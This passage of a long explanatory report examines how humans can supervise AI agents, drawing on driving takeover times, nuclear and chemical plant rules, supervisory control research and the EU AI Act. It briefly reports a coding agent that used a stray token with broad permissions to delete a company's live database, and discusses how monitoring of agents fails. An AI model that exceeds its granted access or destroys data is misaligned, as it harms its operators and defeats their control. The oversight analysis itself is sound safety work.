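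When a crash is imminent, the regulation relies on the system alone. It defines an emergency manoeuvre as one the system performs to avoid a collision or reduce its severity. Uber's design in Tempe, by contrast, left the hardest cases to the person at the wheel, who had the least time to react.

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, identifies the rules as UN Regulation 185 and lists cars, buses and trucks among the vehicles covered. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and keep monitoring the vehicles after they go on sale. The forum also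 amended about 90 older regulations to cover automated vehicles, including those with no steering wheel or pedals.

A vehicle without controls cannot hand over to anyone inside, so it has to reach safety by itself. A May 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), reflects this shift by replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new phrase describes the state the vehicle should reach instead of how it gets there.

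Regulation 185 is probably not in force yet. UN News expected it to take effect within about a month, but in a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) still called it a draft and explained how countries could object. Regulation 157 took effect exactly six months after its notice, according to United Nations treaty records. On the same schedule, Regulation 185 would take effect at the end of January 2027.

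### One person for many cars

Driverless taxis have no safety driver, but their operators employ people to help remotely. In full remote driving, a person steers over a video link, and any delay on the link adds to both response time and halt time. Remote assistance is more common for taxis. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has staff who send information to its cars on request, such as which way around an obstruction is clear. The car normally keeps control, and its software determines how to use the information.

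One person can support many cars if nobody has to watch a car until it requests help. But the car must then be able to detect when it needs help. This arrangement would have suited the Tempe car poorly, because that car did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. A remote assistant can help a car that has stopped and is waiting, but can do almost nothing if a car is driving toward someone and has not detected the danger.

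Waiting for an answer becomes a problem as the number of cars grows. Suppose each car asks for help once an hour, at random times, and each request takes one minute to answer. If a single assistant is busy for a fraction *b* of the time, queueing theory gives the average wait as approximately:

time per request × *b* ÷ (2 × (1 − *b*))

With 20 cars, the assistant is busy a third of the time and a car waits 15 seconds on average. With 40 cars, the average wait is a minute. With 50, it is two and a half minutes, ten times as long as with 20, even though the assistant is still free for ten minutes of every hour.

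The formula also assumes that the cars run into trouble independently, which is often untrue. In December 2025 a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some first sent remote staff a request to confirm. Waymo later explained that so many requests came in that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. If all 20 cars in the example sent requests at the same moment, the last would wait 19 minutes.

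A person who supervises ten agents has the same problem, especially if the agents share a model or a service. One change to the payment company's software could make all ten ask for help at once. The delay in answering them is harmless if each agent does nothing until it gets an answer.

### How much carries over to software agents

The driving times are probably a lower limit for a person supervising an agent. A driver has seen thousands of similar roads and has only a few options, such as braking, steering or continuing. Someone who turns to an agent's log may find unfamiliar code or customer records, and first has to work out what the agent was trying to do. The 83.5 seconds that programmers spent on one hard piece of code is about thirty times the average takeover time.

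A supervisor who takes 25.7 seconds to respond, at the slow end of the range for drivers, lets through five or six of the refund agent's calls. In that time the agent can refund and email one customer and start on the next.

What makes drivers faster or slower to take over probably affects an agent's supervisor in the same direction, but the times in seconds are less likely to carry over. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about simulators, whose times may not match those on real roads even when they correctly show what makes drivers faster or slower. An agent's supervisor is therefore likely to respond sooner to a sound than to a line on a screen, and later when busy with something else. Practice should help too, though a supervisor of a reliable agent gets little of it. The effects may not be the same size, because a supervisor with a hand on the mouse does not have to put down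 a phone and reach for a wheel.

Research on AI agents supports a similar conclusion but has fewer measurements. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They argue that agents shorten the time an operator has to intervene, and that an operator's presence does not prove oversight. When agents delegate work to other agents, less time passes between a failure and its consequences. They leave the testing of human supervision to later research, so their paper gives no response times to compare with those of drivers.

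Software has a large advantage over a car because it can often pause without danger. A car at 130 km/h needs a planned manoeuvre to stop, and its driver has to understand the road while the car is still moving. The refund agent can wait between customers for an hour while the shop owner reads the log, and the only consequence is that refunds arrive later. An agent can therefore stop first and ask for help afterward, which gives the supervisor as much time as they need. It can also stay stopped if nobody answers, as Regulation 157 requires of a car.

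Some agents are more like the car. An agent that is managing an open position in a falling market, or is halfway through moving records between two databases, may do more harm by stopping at once than by finishing the step. Its developers have to design its version of the minimum risk manoeuvre in advance.

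## Design rules that count on no operator action in the first minutes

A nuclear reactor is also hard to stop safely. Its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, so it still needs cooling. Under the 30-minute rule, engineers must design a plant so that its safety does not depend on control room operators acting in about the first 30 minutes of an event. Operators may still act sooner.

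### What the British regulator expects

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects British nuclear sites. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) is a guide for inspectors who review a plant's safety case, the documents in which its owner argues that it is safe. Inspectors expect safety systems to start automatically in response to fast faults, typically those that develop in less than 30 minutes, and to work without human help. The systems must also be large enough that nobody has to start anything by hand early on. A cooling system, for example, needs enough water to last through that period.

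Operators can still add protection by starting a safety system before the automatic signal does, or by trying to restore one that has failed. But while the triggering signal continues, the design should prevent them from switching off or turning down a system that is responding correctly. A similar rule for a payment agent would let its supervisor stop payments at any time, but not override a spending limit while the total still exceeds it.

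The 30-minute rule is meant to make designers provide adequate automatic systems. ONR reasons that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they may be under stress and facing many alarms before they know what has happened. The risk falls as they get time to think. The rule therefore guards against wrong actions at least as much as slow ones. ONR states that the figure of 30 minutes does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Such an analysis would produce a different time for each event and plant.

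In a 1982 cost-benefit estimate, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period of an event and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. These figures, described in the NRC's *Item B-17*, were rough assumptions, not measurements. If they are right, automation would fail 100 times less often than a person early in an event and ten times less often later.

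### The timeline from T0 to T4

ONR's guide divides an event into stages. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling water and an emergency tank takes over automatically. Someone has to open a valve to refill the tank before it runs low. The times below are invented.

| Point | Meaning | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The plant needs a safety system | 0 |
| T1 | An alarm informs the operators | 1 |
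| Tp | The operators have understood the problem and are ready to act | 13 |
| T2 | The safety case may start to count on their action | 31 |
| Tc | The operators have finished the action | 35 |
| T3 | Last moment at which the action can still bring the plant to safety | 50 |
| T4 | The plant is in a safe, stable state | 55 |

The design is acceptable if Tc comes before T3:

T1 + thinking time (at least 30 minutes) + time to carry out the action < T3

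This test is like the one for stopping an agent, but it sets a minimum for the human response time. The plant in the example passes with 15 minutes to spare. If the tank were smaller and T3 came at minute 25, the design would fail, even though the operators would probably have opened the valve by minute 17. The designers would then need a bigger tank or an automatic refill.

The 18 minutes between Tp and T2 are a margin for error in the estimate of thinking time. If the operators needed 40 minutes to understand the fault, T2 would move to minute 41. The 30 minutes apply only once per event, so new information does not start another 30 minutes. ONR also warns inspectors that time is never the only influence on how well people perform, and may not be the main one. Training, procedures and control layout also matter.

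### Other clocks

Western Europe's nuclear regulators have a similar 30-minute rule for reactors, but they measure from the start of the fault, while ONR measures from when the operators can see it. If a leak starts at noon and the first alarm sounds at 12:10, designers cannot rely on the operators until 12:40 under ONR's guide. Under the European rule, they can rely on them from 12:30, only 20 minutes after the alarm. If an agent's mistake stayed hidden for an hour, a 30-minute period measured from the mistake would end before anyone knew about the mistake.

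The European rule lets designers rely on earlier action if they can justify it, clear written procedures exist, and operators regularly practice it on a full simulator. ONR may be moving closer to this approach. A draft revision of its main principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), sets the period without operator action at about 30 minutes "from the fault, unless appropriately justified". Under the draft, designers should also allow for the time people need to understand the situation when they take over from failed automation, a problem that takeover studies examine in drivers. The consultation closed on September 18, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) lists December 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

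The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant as examples of suitable minimums. ONR has not adopted the 60-minute figure and warns that it may be too short. When the control room sends someone to a distant valve, ONR expects designers to allow 30 minutes for diagnosis and add the time needed to pass on the instruction, walk there and turn the valve.

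The American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8 from the American Nuclear Society (ANS), sets a time for each operator action. In *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) tested an early draft of the standard against the performance of real crews. The draft gave operators 5 minutes to recognize a fairly common event and plan a response, 10 minutes for a rarer one and 20 for the most severe. It then added at least 45 seconds for each control they had to use, so an action with three switches in one of the most severe events would need at least 22 minutes and 15 seconds. If the action was needed sooner, the designers had to automate it.

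Beare and colleagues recorded 24 crews from three power companies handling ten simulated events. In eight of the ten, at least 95% of crews could be expected to begin a correct response within the first allowance. But response times did not follow severity. For damaged fuel, one of the most severe events, the 95% mark was 22 seconds, compared with the 20 minutes allowed. For a leaking condenser tube, in the mildest category, it was 322 seconds, slightly more than the 5 minutes allowed. Crews responded quickly when the signal was specific and the response simple, and took longer when they had to work out which of four condensers was leaking or walk to another panel to read a temperature.

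A lone supervisor would probably be slower than these times suggest, because each crew had three or four members and the timing ended when the first of them acted. The crews also left out required steps more than 5% of the time, though the data on such errors were limited.

ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) kept the idea that a safety analysis could count on an operator only if the plant provided a minimum interval for the action. ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed 2024) is broader and includes methods for identifying, calculating and validating the time each manual action needs.

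### Three Mile Island and the history of the rule

*Advanced computerized operator support systems in the FRG* (Büttner, 1985) traces the West German version of the rule to a safety standard of March 1977. Manual action had to be unnecessary in the first 30 minutes, so that operators were free to work out what state the plant was in. They had a lot to look at, since a modern West German control room and its local stations had about 12,000 on-off indicators.

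In 1979, Britain's nuclear inspectors were part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. HSE's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear power reactors*, published that year, already contained both parts of the present rule: safety should not depend on operator action for about the first 30 minutes, and operators should have no way to cancel a correct protective action.

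On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. About two minutes later, emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water. The operators mistakenly thought the system held too much water. Within another three minutes they had shut off one pump and cut back the other, and part of the reactor core later melted. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the accident would have stayed "little more than a minor inconvenience" if they had left the pumps on.

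The operators at Three Mile Island acted fast enough, but they mistakenly cut back the water being pumped into the reactor. A design that kept the pumps running while the reactor needed water would have prevented this, but a longer deadline alone would not have, since nothing required the operators to wait.

In the United States, the NRC had identified the lack of time criteria for operator actions as a safety issue in 1978, and the Three Mile Island accident made the research more urgent. The NRC continued it as part of its plan for improving training simulators. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* lists operator training and human factors engineering, the design of equipment around what people can do, among the areas that changed most. In 2000 the NRC closed the 1978 issue without a new requirement, after its staff concluded that better training, simulators matched to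 each plant and new emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. Büttner wrote in 1985 that West German plants were more automated than those in English-speaking countries.

### How much credit an alarm earns in a chemical plant

Chemical plants and refineries more often rely on a person answering an alarm. Engineers there start from the process safety time, the time between a dangerous deviation and the harm it will cause if nobody acts. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, recommends that operators be able to diagnose the problem, correct it and reach a safe place within half that time.

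Bridges, who runs a safety consultancy, also says the time allowed for the response should be more than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than 10 if someone has to go into the plant. Since this time is at most half the process safety time, the harm must be more than 10 or 20 minutes away, respectively. If a tank would overflow four minutes after its alarm, an operator may well prevent it, but the engineers should not count on that in their calculations.

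Even when operators have enough time to act, they get only modest credit for reducing risk. HSE's guidance on control systems assumes that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, this might fall to one in 100. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* therefore treats an ordinary safety alarm as reducing risk by a factor of up to ten. A company that claims a larger reduction must meet the stricter standards for a safety instrumented system, and the operator counts as part of that system.

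An overflow that would otherwise happen once in ten years would then happen once in 100. Even this ordinary credit requires the operator to succeed nine times in ten, and Bridges suggests that each operator may need to practice the response to each alarm once a year to reach that rate. The photographer watching the file copy would prevent the loss about one time in five.

The response must also be independent of whatever caused the problem. Bridges gives no credit to an operator for correcting their own mistake, because the tiredness or misunderstanding behind it may still be there. An alarm from the plant's control system also gets no separate credit if the engineers have already counted on that system. Both points apply to agents. A shop owner who forgot that some customers buy the same thing twice is unlikely to recognize the resulting refunds as errors, and an agent that misread the orders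 is a poor source of warnings about them.

### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The operators kept one large unit running. A valve in that unit was closed, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up until it overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, where the refinery burns off unwanted gas. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

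The two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or 25 a minute. If they had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds for each one, enough to read about 19 words. They also had to find the cause and correct it.

The explosion came around five hours after the storm first upset the plant, long after a 30-minute allowance would have expired. The operators had plenty of time, but they used much of it dealing with symptoms. An alarm flood makes the useful message harder to find and leaves less time to think about it.

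HSE's guidance on control systems advises companies not to present more alarms than an operator can act on, and to record less important events in a log instead. Büttner describes one way to reduce alarms: software suppresses those that necessarily follow from an event already reported. If a payment agent uses the wrong currency for 50 invoices, its supervisor needs one alarm about the currency, not 50 about the amounts. But the software can group the alarms only if it can detect their common cause.

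### The crane driver and the payments supervisor

ONR accepts that some people can respond reliably in less than 30 minutes. Its example is a crane driver who reacts to an alarm or to a load going out of control. The driver is already at the controls, only a few things can go wrong, and each is obvious. The correct response is always to stop the crane, which makes it safe.

For comparison, suppose a company has an agent pay 120 invoices, one every five seconds. The agent misreads the currency, so every amount is wrong, and the bank makes each payment immediately. A separate program compares the running total with the budget and sounds an alarm after a minute. The company has decided it could cope with 24 wrong payments.

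| Point | Event | Time |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The agent starts paying wrong amounts | 0:00 |
| T1 | The budget alarm sounds | 1:00 |
| T3 | Last moment to press stop and stay within 24 payments | 1:55 |
| Tp | The supervisor understands the problem | 2:30 |
| Tc | The supervisor presses stop | 2:35 |
| T4 | The agent has finished its current payment and stopped | 2:40 |

The supervisor is 40 seconds late, and 32 wrong payments go out. Under the 30-minute rule, the company could not count on the supervisor until minute 31, but the agent would finish at minute 10. Even with a five-minute minimum, it could not count on anyone until 72 payments had gone out. An automatic limit at the same total would stop the agent after about 12. The supervisor still prevents 88 wrong payments, so the job is worth doing. But the company needs the automatic limit to keep wrong payments to 24 or fewer.

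A design might be able to count on the supervisor acting sooner if the supervisor meets the same conditions as the crane driver. The Office for Nuclear Regulation lists seven circumstances in which a plant's owner could argue for counting on operator action within 30 minutes.

| Condition | Does the payments supervisor meet it? |
|---|---|
| Directly involved in the task | Not if they are only watching |
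| Clear signal that a fault has begun | Only if a separate check raises an alarm |
| Little or nothing to decide | Only if they must stop the agent at every alarm |
| No conflicting demands | Not if they have other work or other agents to watch |
| Simple action | Yes |
| Information and equipment at hand | The stop button, yes; the invoices, perhaps not |
| Clear feedback that the action worked | Only if the bank confirms that the payments have ceased |

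Only one of these conditions clearly holds for an ordinary supervisor reading a log. The required action is simple, because the supervisor just has to press a button. The company could meet most of the other conditions by adding a reliable alarm, removing the supervisor's other duties, and telling the supervisor to stop the agent first and investigate afterward.

At that point, software could press the button as well and much faster. Bridges argues for keeping a person in chemical plants partly because a person can recognize a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. But checking for a false alarm is the slow part of the response. That check is worth the time when a shutdown is expensive or dangerous. Pausing a payment agent, like the refund agent, costs little, so the software can stop it and let the supervisor decide whether to restart it.

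### Faults that nobody has listed

The comparison with nuclear plants is weakest on which faults to expect. The 30-minute rule covers a plant's design basis, the faults that its designers have identified in advance and built it to withstand. For each of these faults, they can choose something to measure, such as pressure or water level, and calculate how long the plant can go without operator action. The rule does not cover severe accidents beyond the design basis, and ONR tells inspectors to treat any claim about early operator action in them with "considerable caution".

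Most agent errors are closer to this second group. PocketOS, for example, would probably not have listed the possibility that a coding agent would use a stray token to delete its database. Without such a list, nobody can calculate T3 for each error or choose a measurement that reveals the error.

Designers can still list the harms an agent could cause. An agent can pay out too much money for many reasons, but a cap on total payments limits the loss whatever the reason. The nuclear industry's newer emergency procedures are similar. They are "symptom-based", meaning that operators respond to what the plant is doing, such as losing water, before they know which fault is responsible.

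This works only for harms that a program can measure. A wrong refund to a customer who meant to buy two lamps looks the same in the payments database as a correct refund to someone charged twice for one lamp. A cap could limit the shop's losses, but no alarm would show the owner which of the 14 refunds was wrong.

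## Deciding what the human supervisor should do

A person who is too slow to catch an agent's mistakes as they happen may be more useful in another part of the job. Engineers faced a similar choice in the 1960s, when they wanted to operate machines on the moon from Earth. They developed supervisory control, in which a person plans, instructs and monitors an automated system instead of operating it directly.

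### From remote arms to agents

Teleoperation means working a machine from a distance. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, mentions crude machines for moving earth before 1945. The first modern ones, from about that year, were mechanical arms that let people handle radioactive material from outside a sealed room. Electrical controls and television cameras later let operators work from much farther away, but the greater distance added delay. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and return, so an operator on Earth controlling a machine there sees the result of every movement at least that late.

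For Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, operators worked a remote arm with an artificial delay between their controls and the arm. Most of them adopted the same strategy without prompting. They moved the arm a little, waited to see where it had gone, and moved it again. This "move-and-wait" strategy made the total time predictable:

time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × length of each wait

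A task that takes 20 seconds without delay takes about 44 seconds with eight three-second waits. Nobody can make the signal travel faster, so the operator can save time only by waiting less often.

Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed putting a computer in the remote machine so that it could make limited decisions under supervision from Earth. The operator would give the machine a short goal, and it would make the small corrections itself.

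*A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967) was an early test of this idea. Operators used a pair of simulated fingers on a computer screen to pick up a block and place it in a narrow hole. They could do everything by hand or call on three automatic routines, which picked up the block, searched for the hole, and lowered and released the block. The routines helped somewhat when the task was hard to do by hand, but they reduced the strain of watching closely more than they reduced the time the work took. Operators also needed more training to use them. They still tended to want to see the machine while a routine ran, to reassure themselves that it was doing what they intended.

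With a software agent, the signal is usually fast and most of the delay comes from the person. According to Sheridan, supervisory control helped even without a signal delay when a machine had to react faster than its operator could to avoid a collision or keep from dropping something. The same applies to agents, so software has to handle the fast reactions while the person sets goals and limits.

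An agent keeps working while its supervisor reads, unlike a remote arm, which stayed still while its operator waited for the picture. The supervisor can make the agent pause for each check, and Ferrell's sum then gives the added time, with the person's checking time in place of the signal delay. If the shop owner spends ten seconds checking each of the refund agent's 57 calls, the four-minute job takes nine and a half minutes longer. One ten-second check per customer adds only 2 minutes and 20 seconds, but the check has to come before the refund goes out.

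### Five functions and one coding task

Sheridan divides a supervisor's work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Suppose a school's website sometimes gives two families the same appointment with a teacher, and a developer asks an agent to fix it.

1. **Plan.** The developer decides that the site must refuse a second booking for the same time, that existing bookings must stay, and that the agent needs only a test copy of the database.
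2. **Teach.** The developer writes this down as instructions and gives the agent a password that works only on the test copy.
3. **Monitor.** While watching the agent, the developer sees it write a command that would delete every duplicate booking.
4. **Intervene.** The developer stops the agent and tells it to list the duplicates instead, so that the school can call the families.
5. **Learn.** The developer adds a rule against deleting bookings to the project's permanent instructions.

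The developer has to keep up with the agent only when monitoring and intervening. The developer can spend an hour on any of the other three while the agent does nothing. The early work also limits the damage if the later work fails. If the developer misses the delete command, the agent damages only the test copy.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) studied how well the five functions describe people who supervise coding agents. Their 19 participants had 3 to 26 years of experience and included professional developers, graduate students and a product manager. In a 90-minute video session, each participant spent about 40 minutes on a task from their own project, using their usual agent and thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervise. Park and colleagues derived seven stages of supervision from the diagrams and recordings.

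| Sheridan's function | What the developers did | Stages in the new framework |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Wrote a plan detailed enough to serve as the agent's first instructions | Plan |
| Teach | Gave further instructions, mostly to correct finished work | Teach |
| Monitor | Watched the agent, left it alone, or checked the result afterward | Monitor, Wait, Review |
| Intervene | Told the agent what to change, or changed the code themselves | Teach, Manual Fix |
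| Learn | Sometimes wrote lessons into files that the agent would use next time | Update Assets |

The "Wait" stage matters most for live intervention. Sheridan's supervisor observes the machine while it works, but some of these developers started another agent or did something unrelated. One said, "I just watch YouTube." Another read the output briefly, did something else, and stopped the agent if it seemed badly off course at the next look. An agent can do a lot between looks. The developers made up for this by reviewing the finished work, which is a good way to catch bad code but happens too late to stop the agent from sending an email.

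Park and colleagues then applied the seven stages to 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026. In the first 30, they found 1,114 relevant passages, of which 366 concerned review, 204 planning and only 73 monitoring. This suggests that developers put more effort into planning and reviewing a run than into watching it. But the counts measure how often people write about each stage, not how much time they spend on it. Participants in the first study had also seen Sheridan's framework before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced them. Neither study measured which way of supervising prevents the most errors.

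### How many agents one person can supervise

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats the oversight of agents as a problem of allocating attention instead of issuing commands. Robotics researchers have a simple formula for how far one person's attention can stretch. They call the number of machines that one person can supervise the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

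Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then has to spend on it. If an agent can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, its supervisor can attend to five other agents in the meantime. The fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is therefore six. If the neglect time falls to 1 minute, the fan-out is 1.5, which means the supervisor can keep one agent going and has half the time needed for a second.

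The formula assumes that each agent needs attention just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one. In practice, several may need attention at once. If working times vary randomly around 10 minutes and checks around 2 minutes, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of almost three minutes with six agents and more than one minute with four. If a fault in a shared service stops all six at once, the last one waits ten minutes.

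Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of agents, because a supervisor who switches to another agent has to remember what it was doing. *Leverage Laws* (Loosmore, 2026) counts this switching time as part of every interruption. If switching adds one minute to each two-minute check, the fan-out in the first example drops from 6 to 4.3.

Loosmore also argues that every task requires a certain amount of information from the person. The person can provide it in the plan, in answers during the run or in corrections afterward, so a hasty plan leads to more interruptions and a longer review. This argument is theoretical and has no measurements to support it, but some developers on Reddit similarly reported that a stronger plan let them leave the agent alone for longer and correct it less often.

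The formula's main weakness for safety is that "acceptably" usually means "productively", so neglect time measures how long a machine stays productive, which may be far longer than it stays harmless. The refund agent could work productively for ten minutes yet send its first wrong refund within about 15 seconds. With a neglect time of 15 seconds and an interaction time of 2 minutes, the fan-out is 1.1. Someone who must prevent every wrong refund can therefore supervise at most one such agent, and only if the agent waits during each check.

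### Why monitoring is the weakest function

People get worse at noticing rare signals the longer they watch for them. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more after the first half hour. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as the hardest of Sheridan's five functions to do well over time, because attention drifts and unusual events start to look familiar.

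A person watching an agent's log will rarely come across a harmful call. If one call in 5,000 is harmful and the agent makes a call every five seconds, a harmful one appears about every seven hours. If a better agent makes one harmful call in 50,000, one appears about every 70 hours, or roughly once every two working weeks.

The better agent is still safer overall. Suppose the watcher catches 60% of the first agent's harmful calls but, having grown used to a clean log, only 20% of the second agent's. In 700 hours, the first agent makes 100 harmful calls and the watcher misses 40, while the second makes 10 and the watcher misses 8. Four-fifths fewer harmful calls get through, but the watcher now stops 2 instead of 60, so the company can't count on the watcher for as much protection as before.

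The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but still has to step in when something unusual happens. Practice on a simulator helps only partly, because people can't simulate faults they haven't thought of. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators learn the least from daily work. A company that uses agents to save on staff may therefore have to spend more on training the people who supervise them.

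In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen applies Bainbridge's paper to people who approve agents' plans. These plans are often more than 50 or 100 lines long. They are usually fine, but they sound equally confident when they are wrong, and a reader can easily miss one bad inference deep in the text. Bainbridge recommended giving operators artificial help to notice rare events, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", whereas these agents give their supervisors more to read. Friedrichsen acknowledges, however, that people doing office work often have more time to react than operators in an industrial plant.

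Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise agents spend less time gathering evidence, questioning claims and doing the underlying work, so they gradually lose the skills they need to judge what an agent has done. Beginners may never acquire them. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired supervisor approves plans that sound fluent, developers train on those approvals, and the next model produces plans that are even easier to approve without thinking.

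The evidence for the first part of this argument is mostly indirect. Much of it comes from studies of people using AI for their own work, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Supervising an agent is a different activity, and a developer who reads the agent's code closely might learn from it. The evidence on shortcuts is more relevant. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and approval fatigue would be a problem even without it.

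Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, often as part of a long plan. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. Some developers already do the last of these by choice. One on Reddit periodically rewrites a risky piece of code without the agent "just to keep the map in my head".

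### Moving control to before the run

Bainbridge also observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the supervisor's work to times when there is no such pressure. In what they call anticipatory oversight, a person sets the conditions under which an agent may act, lets it run, then inspects the results and revises the conditions for the next run.

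Their example is an agent that handles email for the head of a research group. It drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, dozens of items an hour. If the head approved every item, the agent would save little time. But checking only the overall pattern would be too late for some mistakes. Before the run, the head therefore writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. For this agent, it might include:

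- **Purposes:** keep correspondence moving, and put students ahead of journalists when their requests conflict.
- **Boundaries:** schedule meetings freely, but never forward an unpublished manuscript.
- **Considerations:** the head has a duty to mentor students, which should guide the agent where no rule applies.
- **Escalation triggers:** ask before declining a second meeting with the same student.

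The last of these restores live intervention, but only at points the head has chosen in advance. A trigger should also make the agent pause. If the agent only sends an alert and carries on, the head must still react quickly enough to stop it, like any other watcher.

An agenda also needs a way to be enforced. An agent may ignore a written instruction, especially in a long run with a lot of other text. Baum and colleagues therefore combine training with technical limits, both inside the agent's software and around it. Coding agents already have a simple version of these limits called hooks, which are small programs that the harness runs automatically at set points. One developer in the Reddit discussions wrote that "a hook is code; it fires every time". For the research group, a hook could block any outgoing email with an unpublished manuscript attached. A hook can't enforce a duty to mentor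 students, so the head has to rely on the agent's judgment for that.

### Objections, and harms nobody specified

One objection Baum and colleagues raise to their own proposal is that it can create an illusion of control. A company can produce a detailed agenda, regular inspection reports and a record of every revision without changing what the agent does. They answer that their requirements make such a pretence easier to identify, but concede that the requirements cannot prevent it.

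Under their definition of control, an agent follows an agenda only if its behavior would change when the agenda changes. The head could test this by forbidding meetings on Fridays, sending the agent a test request for a Friday, and seeing whether it declines. If it accepts, the head has only nominal control. This test works for rules with a clear result, but much less well for a general consideration such as mentoring.

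Another objection is that two people may write equally careful agendas, and only one agenda happens, by luck, to cover the case that arises. Baum and colleagues reply that the person who deployed the agent must answer for the harm either way, by explaining and justifying the agenda, even if nobody deserves blame. This may settle who owes an explanation, but it doesn't stop the harm, so an organization could name a responsible person for every agent and still be unable to prevent any of the agents' mistakes.

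The proposal also takes a lot of work. An agent that handles 30 items an hour gets through 1,200 in a 40-hour week, and the head would need five hours to inspect them at 15 seconds each. The head will probably have to look at samples and totals instead, and may miss a single serious mistake. Baum and colleagues accept that an unsupported person will fail at this, and that employers have to set aside time for it. Their account of responsibility covers one person supervising one or more agents, but it does not yet cover several people sharing the oversight or agents that negotiate with each other, and many companies would need an answer for those cases.

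The hardest case is a harm that nobody specified. Suppose the head had not thought to mention students. Students tend to ask for meetings at short notice, when the calendar is already full, so the agent declines their requests more often than anyone else's. Each refusal is reasonable by itself, and no trigger fires. The head discovers that the students have lost most of their supervision only by inspecting the whole week. The head can then add a rule to protect students from the following week on.

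A trigger for unfamiliar situations would help only if the agent recognized that something important was at stake. Baum and colleagues cite research in which language models did well on prepared ethical cases but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts from other details. An inbox is full of other details, so the agent may not see a pattern in the refusals any sooner than the head does.

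Boundaries can prevent some harms that nobody foresaw if they list what an agent may do instead of what it may not. PocketOS's coding agent deleted a live database. A rule that let the agent change only the staging environment would have prevented this without anyone having to predict it, provided that the hosting company's system enforced the rule. A written rule alone might have failed, because the agent had found a token with broader permissions than PocketOS's founder realized.

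A strict list of permitted actions also blocks useful work. If the research group's agent may write only to people the head has approved, it cannot send a manuscript to a stranger, but it also cannot answer a prospective student. Such a list would not have helped the current students either, because declining meetings was part of the agent's job. The head's main protection against such harms is to inspect the agent's work more often. A daily check would have revealed the pattern after a few refusals instead of a week's worth.

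## What the law asks of a stop button, and whether it gives real control

For some AI systems, organizations will have to ensure that a person can step in, however they arrange the rest of the supervisor's work. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires certain systems to have a stop that a person can use while they run, but it sets no limit on how long the stop may take. South Korea has a law on emergency shutdown, and a bill in the US Congress would introduce another.

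### What Article 14 requires

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight must prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must also match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a system that acts alone should need stronger measures than one that only gives advice.

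The overseer must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies.
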